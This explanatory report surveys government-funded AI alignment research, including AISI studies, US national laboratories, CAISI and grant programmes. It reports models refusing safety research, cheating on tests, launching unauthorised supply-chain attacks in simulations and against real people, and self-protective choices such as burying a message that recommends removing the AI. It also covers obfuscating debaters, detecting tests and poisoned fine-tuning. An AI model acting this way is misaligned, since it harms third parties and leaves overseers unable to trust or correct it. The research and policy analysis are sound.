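Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, built situations in which models sometimes misbehaved, because a test that finds no misbehaviour gives researchers little to explain. They varied the details of these situations and measured how much each detail affected the models' behaviour. They wanted to know how far the misbehaviour was strategic, because the worst fears about AI involve systems that resist human control to achieve a goal.

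The researchers built 11 situations. In one, a model sorts messages for a chief executive and can bury a message that recommends getting rid of the AI. In another, a spam filter can discard a security warning. Within each, they varied 12 details at random. Six would matter to a strategic agent, including whether its goal conflicted with what the humans wanted, whether anyone would review its actions, and whether misbehaving would work. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions about how independently to act. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models made by four companies.

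They analysed the results with a logistic regression, in which each detail raises or lowers the logarithm of the odds of misbehaviour:

log(odds) = *b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂

Here *b* is the starting level for a given model and situation, and each *c* is the effect of one detail. Measured in odds, a rise from 1% to 2% is about the same size as a rise from 33% to 50%, since both roughly double the odds, although the second rise is 17 times as large in percentage points.

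The researchers compared the strategic details with the others by measuring how much the regression's fit improved with the strategic details alone (*A*), with the others alone (*B*), and with all 12 (*C*). They defined the strategic share as (*A* − *B* + *C*) / 2*C*. This is the average of the improvement from adding the strategic details first (*A*) and from adding them last (*C* − *B*), divided by the total improvement (*C*). If *A* were 60, *B* were 50 and *C* were 100, the share would be 55%.

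The share was slightly above half. For most of the 17 models with enough data, it was between 30% and 70%, and it showed no clear trend as models became more capable. Giving a model a goal or putting it in conflict with the humans had some of the largest effects, and when either had a clear effect, it increased misbehaviour in 92% of cases. Whether misbehaving would achieve anything had little effect. This is some evidence that the models weren't calculating consequences, but the researchers admit they had made this detail less obvious than the conflicts and threats.

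More capable models seemed more sensitive to conflicts with humans. However, in the situation where this effect was especially large, the newest Claude models often just asked the user to clarify an instruction before sending an urgent email. This counted as misbehaviour because they had not done what the user asked, but it was not serious defiance.

Järviniemi and colleagues say that their basic approach isn't new and that their contribution is rigour. Researchers in this field often adjust a scenario until a model misbehaves. If removing a threat to the model then reduces the misbehaviour, they may conclude that the threat caused it, even though almost any change to such a finely tuned scenario could have the same effect. Järviniemi and colleagues also had to adjust their scenarios, because the first versions typically produced no misbehaviour. They tried to avoid this error by testing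 each adjustment on randomly chosen models and combinations of details, and they registered their research questions in advance.

The scenarios are still artificial, much of the misbehaviour was mild, and some models showed that they suspected a test. The researchers aren't sure whether a strategic share of one half is high or low.

Any well-funded outside group could have done this study, because the models were public. AISI has released the code and transcripts so that others can check it. AISI could pay for hundreds of thousands of samples and draw on its colleagues' work. The statistical software came from elsewhere in the institute, and the emphasis on proper controls owes a lot to a critique that Christopher Summerfield and others wrote of earlier research. Summerfield also worked on AISI's study of sycophancy.

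### Sycophancy and the way people ask

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. AISI studied it because, according to its *Ask Don't Tell* post, it matters more as people turn to chatbots for advice on their health, relationships and careers. The paper *Ask don't tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sycophancy depends on how users phrase their messages. It compared questions with statements, and varied how certain the user sounded, whether the statement was in the first person, and whether it affirmed or denied something. For example, a user might ask whether a diet works or state that it definitely does.

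Dubois and colleagues found much more sycophancy in response to statements than to questions. It rose steadily with the user's certainty, and first-person statements made it worse. Turning the statement into a question before answering it reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic. Developers could build this step into a product, and users can do it themselves.

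An outside group could certainly have done this study, and similar ones soon appeared. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* cites AISI's paper and examines the effect of tag questions, such as the "right?" in its title, across 106 models. Work on that scale does not require privileged access.

*SWAY* (2026) tests a different remedy, a prompt that makes the model reason about counterfactual versions of the question. The prompt brought sycophancy close to zero in most models, whereas a plain instruction worked for some and did nothing or made matters worse for others. The counterfactual prompt can also overcorrect. Claude Haiku already leaned slightly against the user, scoring −0.081 where zero means no sycophancy, and the prompt lowered its score to −0.374.

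AISI's only obvious advantage in this work was having good researchers with time for the problem. The remedy is new, but varying several features of a message in a structured way is a standard technique in psychology. Without AISI, someone else would probably have done similar work within months.

### A theory of debate

AISI staff have also worked on a known flaw in oversight by debate between two AI systems. In one version, a debater supports an answer by splitting it into smaller claims. The opponent picks one to attack, the debater splits that claim again, and they continue until the claim is simple enough for a person to check. A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an easy question into claims so difficult that neither side can find the false one, even if both know one exists. The honest opponent then loses for lack of computing power. Debaters in an earlier experiment arrived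 at this tactic on their own.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the first debater, Alice, still splits the answer into claims, but the second, Bob, now only has to estimate how probable each claim is. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If Alice has made her argument so obscure that even she can't find the false claim, she can't reliably show that any of Bob's estimates is wrong.

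The paper proves two main results. An honest Bob can, on average, defeat a dishonest Alice without using much more computing power than she does. An honest Alice can defeat any dishonest Bob, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the claims' probabilities have little effect on the conclusion.

Suppose, for example, that a conclusion depends on 100 independent claims all being true. If Bob lowers the probability of each claim from 100% to 99%, the probability of the conclusion falls to about 37%, yet Alice would struggle to show that he was wrong about any single claim. To keep out false answers, debate under these rules rejects fragile arguments like this one even when they are correct.

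In its 2025 agenda, AISI had anticipated that a solution might need strict assumptions about stability. The theorem doesn't settle the questions that AISI listed there as answerable only by experiment, such as whether stability is a problem in practice and whether debate measurably improves performance.

The protocol is a new method, but very little of the work on it required a government. Two of the three original authors worked at Google DeepMind. The third, AISI's chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, had helped to invent debate in 2018, before AISI existed. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three outside researchers, from the University of California, Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin, found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the revised paper in July 2026.

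By then Irving had left AISI. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls it his favourite job so far, and says he is returning to California for family reasons and will start a nonprofit for alignment research. Employees like him are very hard to replace. AISI can no longer direct his research, but a government could still support it with a grant.

### Findings since July 2026

AISI's newest results are less reassuring than those of its sabotage tests. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability tests. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software or services that the real target depends on.

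In August, AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October, it published a study of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack.

These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. In the sabotage tests, researchers looked for models that would secretly damage their assigned work. A model that cheats or attacks a third party may instead be trying too hard to finish its task, and hundreds of sabotage scenarios could easily miss that.

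AISI found the cheating during capability tests, which shows an advantage of doing capability and alignment testing in one place. Because AISI already runs capability tests on new models, its alignment researchers can search the transcripts for misbehaviour that nobody set out to measure. A university group that studied only alignment would have fewer chances to notice such misbehaviour, although a private evaluator that did both kinds of testing would have the same advantage. In autumn 2026 AISI also released Transect, a free tool that helps testers decide which parts of an agent's work to examine closely, so outside groups can now do more of this themselves.

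Evaluation awareness may become harder to deal with. In April 2026 AISI's engineers put an open-source agent inside a sealed test environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. If an agent can learn that much from its surroundings, researchers can't rely on a realistic conversation alone to disguise a test.

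### Whether developers have changed anything

The clearest accounts of developers acting on AISI's findings concern misuse. Xander Davies, who leads the Red Team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the weaknesses his team finds and then report back. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. Developers can act on a vulnerability fairly easily because both sides can repeat the attack to check whether it still works. It is much less clear how developers should respond when a model continues sabotage begun by someone else 7% of the time.

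The fall in refusals to help with safety research is the best candidate for an alignment improvement that AISI's work influenced. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused in the first round of tests, and Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never did in the second. AISI calls this an improvement but doesn't claim credit for it. Anthropic's staff could well have noticed the problem without AISI's help, and they had their own reasons to fix it, since such refusals are a nuisance to any developer that does safety research.

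AISI's finding that Mythos Preview did poorly on the half-finished tasks is unlikely to explain Opus 4.7's perfect score on them, because AISI reported on unreleased versions of both models in the same round.

Anthropic responded directly to the incident that AISI disclosed in August. In a post about separate incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic said it also planned an alignment assessment of AISI's transcripts. This shows that a developer took the evidence seriously, although it is a plan to study the problem and not yet a change to a model.

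AISI's researchers are also at a disadvantage when suggesting remedies. They help developers' safety teams with alignment training, but The New York Times reports that they don't receive information about how companies train their top models. They can show that a model has a bad tendency, but not which part of its training produced it. A developer's own staff can change the training and test the model again. If AISI published its recommendations after each alignment test and the developer's response, outsiders could judge much better whether the tests make models safer.

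## US national laboratories and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US Energy Department's 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, while AISI has about 100 technical staff. In 2023 and 2024, laboratory leaders, department officials and senators proposed a very large AI programme for the laboratories that included alignment. Congress later funded some of the work on using AI in science, but no publicly known alignment programme followed. CAISI, the other obvious place for such research in the US government, has $10 million a year and mostly tests what models can do.

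### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

Laboratory staff set out their first plan in *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, a 200-page report from the summer of 2023. *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress* (Taylor, 2023) lists the six areas they proposed. They wanted to build general-purpose models for science and to use AI to replace slow simulations with quick approximations, design new materials, control complex machines such as particle accelerators, choose and run experiments, and write software.

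All six are uses of AI. The report does describe the inability to tell how a model reaches its conclusions as a problem, but mainly because scientists would struggle to validate the results and would be slow to adopt the tools. This concern only partly overlaps with alignment, since a physicist can check a model's prediction about a fusion plasma against an experiment without knowing how the model arrived at it, while a researcher who suspects a model of deceiving people needs to know why it gave a particular answer.

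Rick Stevens, who runs computing research at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago and helped lead the report, told an advisory committee that the AI initiative could be several times larger than the $1.8 billion supercomputer project the department was just finishing. But Congress had capped spending, and both chambers were proposing to cut the department's computing research by 5%, to just over $1 billion. The committee's chair, Dan Reed, thought that only an emergency appropriation could fund the initiative, and Congress never passed one. Stevens also said that the department was "probably not the right organization" to lead on monitoring and regulating AI.

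Stevens explicitly asked for alignment research at a Senate hearing that September. According to Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach*, he told senators that the country needed "fundamental R&D on alignment and AI safety" and that nobody yet knew how to align models with human values or how to measure success. He also wanted to use supercomputers and other AI systems to assess models automatically, since by his count there were more than 1,000 language models in the United States and more than 100 in China, too many to check by hand. But his examples of a safe model were one that "doesn't know how to build a pandemic" and one that won't help students do something risky. These examples concern a model's capabilities and its safeguards against misuse, not whether it follows its developer's intentions when nobody is trying to misuse it.

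In 2024 the Energy Department turned these ideas into a plan called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology, or FASST. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski tried to write it into law that summer with the *Department of Energy AI Act*. The bill would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years. It would also have required the hiring and training of at least 500 new researchers and the creation of at least eight AI centres inside the laboratories. Each centre would have received at least $30 million a year for five to seven years, with a possible extension of another five.

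The bill defined alignment as research that aims to "make AI systems behave in line with human intentions". It listed alignment among the department-wide research topics, alongside risks, reliability, safety and trustworthiness, but the senators reserved no money for it. The eight centres, which would mostly have applied AI to science, energy and national security, would have received at least $240 million a year. However, less than 4% of the total would have matched AISI's entire budget, so even a small share could have funded a lot of alignment research.

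A separate part of the bill would have created a programme to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI. The seven risks it had to cover included deceiving a human operator and acting autonomously against human intentions. The bill described all seven as "abilities" of AI, so, like the British plan of 2023, it covered what models can do rather than what they tend to do.

The bill lapsed in January 2025, when that Congress ended. FASST never got the dedicated funding its backers wanted, but much of its scientific content survived the change of president. The 2025 budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, required the department to have the laboratories prepare scientific data for AI and develop "self-improving" models for science and engineering. Both tasks closely match provisions in the 2024 bill, but the law includes no equivalent of the bill's alignment research.

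### What the laboratories do now

The largest current effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department is to combine the laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI models into one platform to speed up research. The government has pledged $5 billion for AI in the scientific research it backs, although overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

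The U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) groups the department's uses of AI under departmental operations, national security, scientific discovery and energy. One tool searches 120,000 environmental documents to speed up permits. Other projects predict how fusion plasmas behave or help to design and maintain nuclear warheads.

Some of the national security work is closer to alignment. At Livermore, the AI Assurance Testbed checks models for vulnerabilities, resistance to deliberate attack and suitability for energy systems, so that engineers can build secure AI for the power grid. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, has published a method for judging how far to trust an AI system in high-stakes work. It also funds mathematics for verifying results that AI produces, and tests whether models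 could help someone build a nuclear weapon. This work is useful, and reliable systems are easier to control, but a model that resists every outside attack can still mislead its own users.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee set up its Center for AI Security Research in 2023 to study how attackers could fool, corrupt or exploit AI systems, including those that governments use for cybersecurity and biometric identification. This is security research, but it overlaps somewhat with alignment. An attacker who tampers with training data can leave a model with a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain trigger. Methods for finding that behaviour might also find hidden behaviour that arose in training by accident.

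Argonne's AuroraGPT project has trained language models for science on the lab's Aurora supercomputer. Researchers who train a model themselves can inspect all the training data and every intermediate version, which AISI can't do with a company's model. In principle, Argonne could use the intermediate versions to find when during training a bad tendency appears. However, its models are much weaker than the best private ones, and the project's purpose is to help scientists.

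Individual laboratory researchers have come closer still to alignment research. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), which Bhavya Kailkhura of Livermore wrote with university colleagues, tested how shrinking a language model to make it cheaper to run affects properties such as fairness, ethics and resistance to attack. Storing the model's numbers with moderately less precision did little harm, but deleting parts of the model did much more. The paper studies whether models behave as people want, but not whether they pursue aims of their own. Since it used open models and had university co-authors, it is weak evidence that such work needs a national laboratory.

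Nobody publishes a figure for what the laboratories spend on alignment. Judging by the stated purpose of the public programmes, nearly all the money goes to using AI, much less goes to security and reliability, and only scattered projects do alignment research in the strict sense. The laboratories may do more alignment research in secret.

### How a laboratory starts new research

Laboratory scientists can study alignment only if someone funds their time. Most of their funding comes from programme offices in Washington, which receive it from Congress each year and assign it to laboratories. Programmes can be very large and last many years, as the supercomputer project did, but each one needs an office that wants the work and approval from Congress.

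Programme offices sometimes restrict competitions to proposals led by national laboratories. The U.S. Department of Energy announced one such competition in *The Transformational AI Models Consortium* (2025) and expected to make a single two-year award of up to $30 million. Lead researchers needed permanent posts and had to receive at least half their pay from a national laboratory. Universities and companies could join only as partners. Applicants had 24 days, from 22 August to 15 September, to assemble a team and submit a proposal.

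The winner's main job was to prepare scientific data, organise the teams that would build self-improving models, and work out how scientists could best use the models. Applicants could consider developing tools to explain a model's workings or its individual outputs, which is about as close as the research description comes to alignment. The omission is odd, because one would especially want to check the alignment of a system that improves itself and runs experiments.

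The third source is a laboratory's internal discretionary fund, called Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD). Livermore's scientists compete for this money to pursue their own ideas. With the department's approval, directors can spend up to 7% of their laboratory's budget this way at the weapons laboratories and up to 6% at most others. A laboratory with a $2 billion budget and a 6% limit could spend $120 million a year. Single projects range from roughly $100,000 for a feasibility study to a few million dollars a year, and normally last no more than three years.

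| Source of money | Who chooses the work | Size | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme office | Officials in Washington, within Congress's budget | $1.8 billion for the supercomputer project | Several years, with new money each year |
| Centres in the 2024 bill (never passed) | Officials, after a competition among laboratories | At least $30 million a year each | 5–7 years, renewable for 5 |
| 2025 laboratory-only call | Officials, after a competition among laboratories | Up to $30 million in total | 2 years |
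| Internal discretionary fund | The laboratory's director | About $100,000 to a few million dollars a year per project | Up to 3 years |

The internal fund is the most realistic way to start alignment research, because a director who thinks the subject is important can pay for a small team without waiting for Washington. After three years the team needs a regular sponsor, and an alignment project, unlike one on new battery materials, might not have an obvious programme office to turn to. Any of the centres in the 2024 bill that chose to work on alignment would have avoided this problem.

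The laboratories also "work for all the other agencies", as David Turk, then deputy energy secretary, told senators at the 2023 hearing. CAISI could in theory commission alignment research from Livermore or Argonne, but one centre of the size proposed in the 2024 bill would cost three times CAISI's annual budget.

### What the laboratories could bring to alignment

In September 2025 the Energy Department operated the world's three fastest supercomputers. Most published alignment experiments only run existing models, so they don't need that much computing power. A supercomputer would be more useful for training. Researchers could run an experiment few universities could afford, training dozens of versions of a large open model with different hidden flaws and testing which detection methods find the flaws.

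A team using the department's biggest machines might spend months adapting its tools, because the machines use chips from AMD and Intel, while AI researchers write most of their software for Nvidia's chips first. The team would also have to compete for computing time with climate scientists and, at Livermore, weapons designers. Congress may make it easier for outsiders to get computing power. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted 29–0 in June 2026 to give a permanent legal basis to the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computers, data and tools.

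Some testing requires staff with security clearances, but most alignment research isn't secret, so the laboratories' mix of disciplines looks more valuable than their clearances. For three decades, the weapons laboratories have had to judge without test explosions whether nuclear warheads would work. They test components, run simulations and argue about how much confidence the results justify. Alignment researchers face a similar problem, because nobody can safely test how a very capable model would behave if it had a real chance to escape human control.

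The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. Weapons scientists know the relevant physics and have data from about a thousand past explosions. No comparable theory predicts how a neural network will behave in a new situation, and a network, unlike a warhead, may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The laboratories could contribute their habits of careful inference, but they would have to develop most of the science from scratch.

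The laboratories' own use of AI may be a better opportunity for alignment research. If an agent chooses and runs experiments on new materials, scientists can check whether it reported its failures honestly, because the instruments record the results independently. AISI had to simulate an AI company for its sabotage tests, but a laboratory could study agents doing real work with real consequences, and would have a practical reason to do so.

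The national laboratories already have some access to the good models that alignment research would need. The Department of Energy describes "AI Jam Sessions" at which staff try out private companies' models early. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for use by the three weapons laboratories. But these arrangements are meant to get scientists using the models. Alignment researchers may also need to see a model's full reasoning, study its internal activity or test a version without safeguards, and permission to use a model for physics doesn't necessarily include any of that.

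### CAISI's job and its resources

CAISI's advantage over the laboratories is that it deals with developers directly. Under President Biden, leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In June 2025, the Commerce Department changed CAISI's name and priorities. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, reported that CAISI would now be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. Its other tasks included helping industry write voluntary standards.

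By October 2026 the administration had renamed the body again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. The remit on NIST's CAISSI page closely follows that of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", so it makes sense to treat CAISI and CAISSI as one organisation. CAISI's duties include capability testing, in the form of leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Its "collaborative research" with industry could include alignment, but the wording does not require it.

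Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. If each employee costs $250,000 with overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million "insufficient". He proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million, slightly more than AISI gets, and to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. He withdrew both because he didn't yet know what the right numbers were.

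CAISI has also had trouble keeping leaders. In April 2026, the administration hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News. Chris Fall then held the job for three months. NIST had already lost staff in the dismissals of early 2025. According to CAISI's careers page, updated at the end of September (NIST, 2026), neither the Frontier Assessment team nor the Partnerships team was hiring. The page doesn't mention alignment in its description of either team. Frontier Assessment designs ways to test models, such as measuring partial progress on hard tasks, and Partnerships manages agreements with developers and writes guidelines.

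### What CAISI has tested and published

Some of CAISI's tests have nevertheless produced evidence about alignment. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on the most secure model it tested from the Chinese company DeepSeek were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. That December it published examples of models cheating in its evaluations, for instance by looking up solutions to hacking exercises online. AISI later found cheating in its cyber tests in much the same way.

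CAISI has since gained wider access to models. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release and "targeted research". CAISI also renegotiated earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions. It now has the kind of access that AISI used for its sabotage studies, so the main obstacles to similar work are its small staff and its mandate.

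The public now sees less of CAISI's results. The administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, June 2026). By August, members of Congress were asking why. CAISI still releases some material. In November, it asked for public comments on draft guidance about measuring how much AI improves what people can do (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Its partners can also publish. In October, the company Scale released a test of the risks that models pose in chemistry, the first from its partnership with CAISI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

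CAISI still publishes guidance on how to test models but doesn't publish its own tests of them. This is a loss for alignment, because other researchers can use a guideline to design their own experiments but can't learn from it whether a particular model cheated or lied.

### Who directs American testing

CAISI and the laboratories would complement each other well. CAISI has agreements with developers, and the laboratories have the computers and far more scientists. They have worked together before. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute set up a taskforce on AI and national security that included the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, and after the 2025 change of purpose the department was still one of the agencies CAISI was to coordinate with. But this cooperation concerned risks such as nuclear and chemical weapons, and nobody has announced a joint alignment programme.

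In 2026 the White House gave other agencies a larger part in testing. Trump's June executive order on frontier models gave the director of the National Security Agency a central role in a new classified scheme. The director helps set the standard for dangerous cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The government then asks the developers of those models to give it up to 30 days' access before releasing them to selected partners.

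The scheme covers only cyber capabilities, though thirty days would also be enough for some alignment evaluations. The Federation wants independent assessors to check the National Security Agency's judgement. It proposes using federally funded research centres, because their contracts restrict work for others and they don't depend on developers for money. It names four that work closely with the defence and security agencies, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory, but none of the four belongs to the Energy Department. The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but hadn't released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

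In October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Director of national intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). It will consult groups including consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is unclear what authority, if any, the task force has over CAISI, or how it relates to the national laboratories.

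Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the administration had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that CAISI will soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

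## Grants and contracts, and what the same money buys each way

No US agency has a public alignment programme to match AISI's, and Britain is also the fullest example of a government funding alignment research by outsiders. In July 2025 AISI opened the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research at universities, nonprofits and companies. AISI announced 60 grants in February 2026 and promised a second round for that summer, but by August it no longer expected to hold one that year.

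### Who pays and who chooses

The fund opened with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI led it, with partners including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic, the charity Schmidt Sciences, and ARIA, the UK agency for high-risk research. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits. The fund was large for the field. Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder of such work, had spent only about $12 million (£9 million) on technical alignment and oversight the year before, according to an estimate in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

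OpenAI, Microsoft and others later joined the fund and brought its total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not influence the selection of projects and would only let the fund support more of those that experts had already vetted.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) set two broad goals: stopping AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and building systems that don't try to. AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides these goals into questions for particular disciplines, so that an economist or a cognitive scientist can find a problem in their field. Some areas get far more detail than others, and AISI says this mostly reflects what its researchers and their collaborators had worked on. Applicants could also propose other work. A board of seven outside experts, including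 the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, advises on the fund's direction.

Applicants first sent an outline, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. AISI researchers, whom the fund calls research sponsors, judged the outlines on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. A sponsor then spent three or four weeks helping each shortlisted applicant improve the proposal.

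After that the sponsors had no say. A separate panel reviewed the full applications and a selection board made the decisions. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors were excluded because they might become advocates for projects they had helped to write. Under the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder could also score applications by its own criteria.

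Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. Recipients can also get computing credits and regular advice from a sponsor, typically in a monthly call. They own their inventions, but the fund may use them free of charge. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers have reported on agreed milestones. Universities can manage this more easily than small nonprofits with little cash. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends.

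AISI recommended that projects it paid for directly last four to six months, and that others last six to 24 months. It seems to have been flexible about this, since at least one grant from its parent department runs for two years. By comparison, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives its biologists seven years of unrestricted money.

### The first round and the missing second one

The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or roughly one application in 13. The average grant works out at £450,000.

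Several winners are people a government institute would struggle to hire, because they have senior university posts and no obvious reason to join the British civil service. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour, and they are applying that work to AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method for models that should make the result easier to predict.

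Another grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to design an AI system with as little tendency as possible to pursue goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero and sits on the fund's advisory board. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage of assessment, but the field is so small that a fund that wants the best advisers will often end up paying their organisations.

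One grant pays for five full-time researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, for two years. They are studying how models detect that they are being tested and how to reduce the problem. AISI's own sabotage tests have the same problem, so its in-house researchers should be able to use the results directly.

Most of the projects have been running for less than a year. One early result comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which the Alignment Project partly funded. Most of the team work at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact. The paper examines a popular response to the problem that a developer can't show a model the right behaviour for every situation it will meet. The developer trains the model on many documents about the principles it should follow, before the usual fine-tuning on examples, hoping that the model will then apply those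 principles where it has seen no examples.

The researchers invented a world in which a model chooses crews for trading ships, either by following a charter of seven rules or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained an open model on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of text about following the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both methods led to the same choice. When the two methods later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

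They repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over the charter, and the model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. Yet the two versions showed equal knowledge of the charter in ordinary conversation and endorsed it at about the same rate, so asking a model about its principles may reveal very little about whether it will act on them.

The documents also helped less than one might hope with rules that the examples never demonstrated. The model followed those rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not read about the charter. Most of that gain disappeared when the researchers also removed demonstrations of these rules from the documents, leaving only descriptions.

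Baines and colleagues acknowledge that developers may use better versions of the method in private, but their work is still useful evidence about a technique that people hope will work on much more powerful systems. It required only open models and money for computing, so a grant was a good way to pay for it.

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced in February 2026 that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute (AISI) page *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, without giving a reason, although AISI still expected to offer other academic grants.

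Several of the people behind the fund were leaving around that time. The founders of Geoffrey Irving's new nonprofit, Resolution, include Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project. More of the team's researchers joined them. Their departure could plausibly explain the missing round, but AISI hasn't confirmed this.

### Other grants and contracts

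AISI's smaller Challenge Fund covers AI security more broadly and gives £50,000 to £200,000 per project. Under the timetable on the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, applicants should get a decision within eight to ten weeks if work on the full proposal takes the usual two weeks. AISI has also funded 20 projects on risks to infrastructure and society, such as AI failures in hospitals or power grids.

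Canada pays for its part of the Alignment Project through the research organisation CIFAR. Two researchers at Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, each received computing resources and $165,000 for a year, with an option to extend for another (Amii, 2026). CIFAR funded four Canadian projects this way, so Canada could use Britain's selection process without building one of its own.

The US National Science Foundation took a more traditional approach in 2023 with Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme that Open Philanthropy helped fund. It offered university teams up to $800,000 over three years, with more for larger projects. Three years is long enough to hire a doctoral student and train them for much of a degree, which the Alignment Project's terms largely prevent. But the programme covered the safety of machine learning in general, including systems such as self-driving cars,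 so only some of the money went to alignment.

ARIA gives one expert, called a programme director, much more control. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to build AI systems that come with mathematical evidence of their safety. The teams listed on ARIA's *Funded projects* page include specialists in category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics) and formal verification (the use of proofs to check that software behaves as specified). A director can make different teams' work fit together, which the Alignment Project's sponsors can't easily do with 60 separate grants. But the whole programme depends on one approach being right.

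With a contract, the government buys a specific piece of work. In 2025 the EU AI Office put about €9 million of technical work out to tender, including evaluations of whether people could lose control of an AI system. Contracts work better for buying tests that a regulator knows it needs than for funding exploratory research.

Governments can also give researchers computing power instead of cash. UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, gives them time on public supercomputers. This helps a professor who already has a team, but not a nonprofit that has to pay salaries.

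### What £10 million a year buys

Suppose a government has £10 million a year for alignment research and can either hire staff or give grants. The cost of one researcher for a year is roughly:

pay × (1 + employer's costs) × (1 + overheads) + computing

AISI advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000 in 2025, so the midpoint, £105,000, is a reasonable figure for in-house pay. £45,000 is realistic for a British university researcher a few years past a doctorate. Pensions and employer's taxes add about 30% to both. The example sets overheads, such as offices and administration, at 20% of labour costs, the flat rate in the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*.

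Each researcher also gets £40,000 a year for computing. If the fund used all of Amazon's credits, they came to about £83,000 for each of the 60 projects, or roughly £40,000 per person for a two-person team over a year.

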